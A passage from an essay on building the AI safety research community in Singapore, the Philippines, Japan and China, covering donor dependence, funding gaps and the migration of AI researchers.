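The engineer also notes that FAR.AI opened its office in the same month that Singapore published its new research priorities, but accepts that one may not have caused the other. It very probably didn't, since opening an office takes longer than a few weeks. FAR.AI says it had been building relationships with IMDA, the Cyber Security Agency and NUS for some time, and its Singapore projects are about chatbot persuasion and the security of AI agents, not verification. Having government agencies that wanted research and would work with outsiders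 seems to have mattered more than having a single national speciality.

The Philippines is a much weaker example. SAIPH has a clear subject and access to lawmakers, but it found no donors for its study of chip controls and does not appear to have published how many people it pays. The engineer gives no figures for how many Filipino researchers have stayed. Giving evidence to a House working group is useful but unpaid, and someone who can afford to do it for a year may not be able to do it for five.

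Koskinen and the engineer are mostly talking about different people. The engineer's argument fits the institute well, because the institute has money but still needs to persuade experienced testers to come. It fits Shiba AI Lab's researchers less well, since they already live in Japan and have chosen their own subjects. The people Koskinen knows who gave up did so because nobody would pay them. A national strategy would have helped them only if it had come with salaries. For those already doing the work, lack of money is probably the larger obstacle. But AI Safety Tokyo said in 2025 that it lacked people with time and energy more than it lacked money, and that money could buy some of that time.

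### How much depends on American donors?

FAR.AI received more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, about 14 times what Koskinen thinks Japan needs. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists its main supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all based in the United States. Some of their money now pays for work in Singapore, but through FAR.AI, an American organisation with a long list of publications. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, mentioned AI Safety Tokyo on its website as an example of work it might fund, but by 2025 had never funded the group.

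This dependence makes small groups fragile. FAR.AI can lose one donor and carry on, whereas WhiteBox relied on the Long-Term Future Fund for most of its money. If funders in California changed their priorities, a course in Manila could close even if it was going well. Koskinen hopes that more money will be available if Anthropic sells shares to the public, but that would deepen the dependence on one American industry.

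AI Safety Tokyo helped run the Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) in Tokyo in 2024 and 2025, but the 2026 conference took place in Oxford. Koskinen sees the move as a compliment to the people who built the conference and as a sign that Tokyo lacked the money to keep it.

### Where do Asian AI researchers go?

No public data set follows safety researchers from Asia, so the best evidence concerns AI researchers in general. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that the United States was still the leading destination for top researchers. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

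Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Singapore and Switzerland now have the most AI researchers and developers per head, at about 110 for every 100,000 people. ETV Bharat, using Stanford's figures, reported that India still had the largest net outflow in 2025, more than twice Canada's.

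China keeps more of its researchers. The *China AI Atlas*, an early version of a website by Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective, is built from conference profiles and finds that 79% of people with Chinese doctorates in AI now work in China. Those who leave and later return tend to do so after seven to ten years, so an organiser in Beijing who needs a mentor now would have a long wait for one to come back.

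These figures describe people who publish at major conferences, which most people who finish a bootcamp have not done. Carnegie Endowment (2025) shows how organisers could collect better data. It updated the study and work records of a sample of 675 researchers from a 2019 conference to see whether the Chinese researchers in America had stayed.

### Is it a loss when a graduate leaves?

How much is lost when a graduate moves abroad depends on what she would have done at home. People everywhere can use a method for detecting deception in AI models, and a researcher from Manila will probably find one sooner in Berkeley, with good colleagues and plenty of computing power. If her alternative was a job in a Manila bank, Philippine AI safety loses almost nothing when she leaves, because nobody there was going to pay her to do safety research. The field as a whole gains a researcher, unless an equally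 good candidate would have taken the post.

The loss when a graduate moves abroad is much greater if she is a mentor or an organiser. Suppose she would have supervised four beginners a year in Manila, and one of them each year would have become a safety researcher only because of her help. After three years she would have added three people to the field, so moving to Berkeley would have to make her own work about four times as valuable to compensate. The numbers are invented, and few recent graduates could supervise anyone that well, but the example shows why keeping one experienced person can matter more than training another class of beginners.

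Officials and local testers are harder still to replace, and a foreign institute gains little from what they know about Manila.

People who leave can also create jobs at home. SASH's founder runs it mainly from London and has hired in Singapore. FAR.AI is willing to employ people in other countries, so a researcher can join an American team without moving. Remote staff can still teach on Saturdays if their employer allows them the time, and this may be the cheapest way to find the senior people lacking in Manila and Tokyo.
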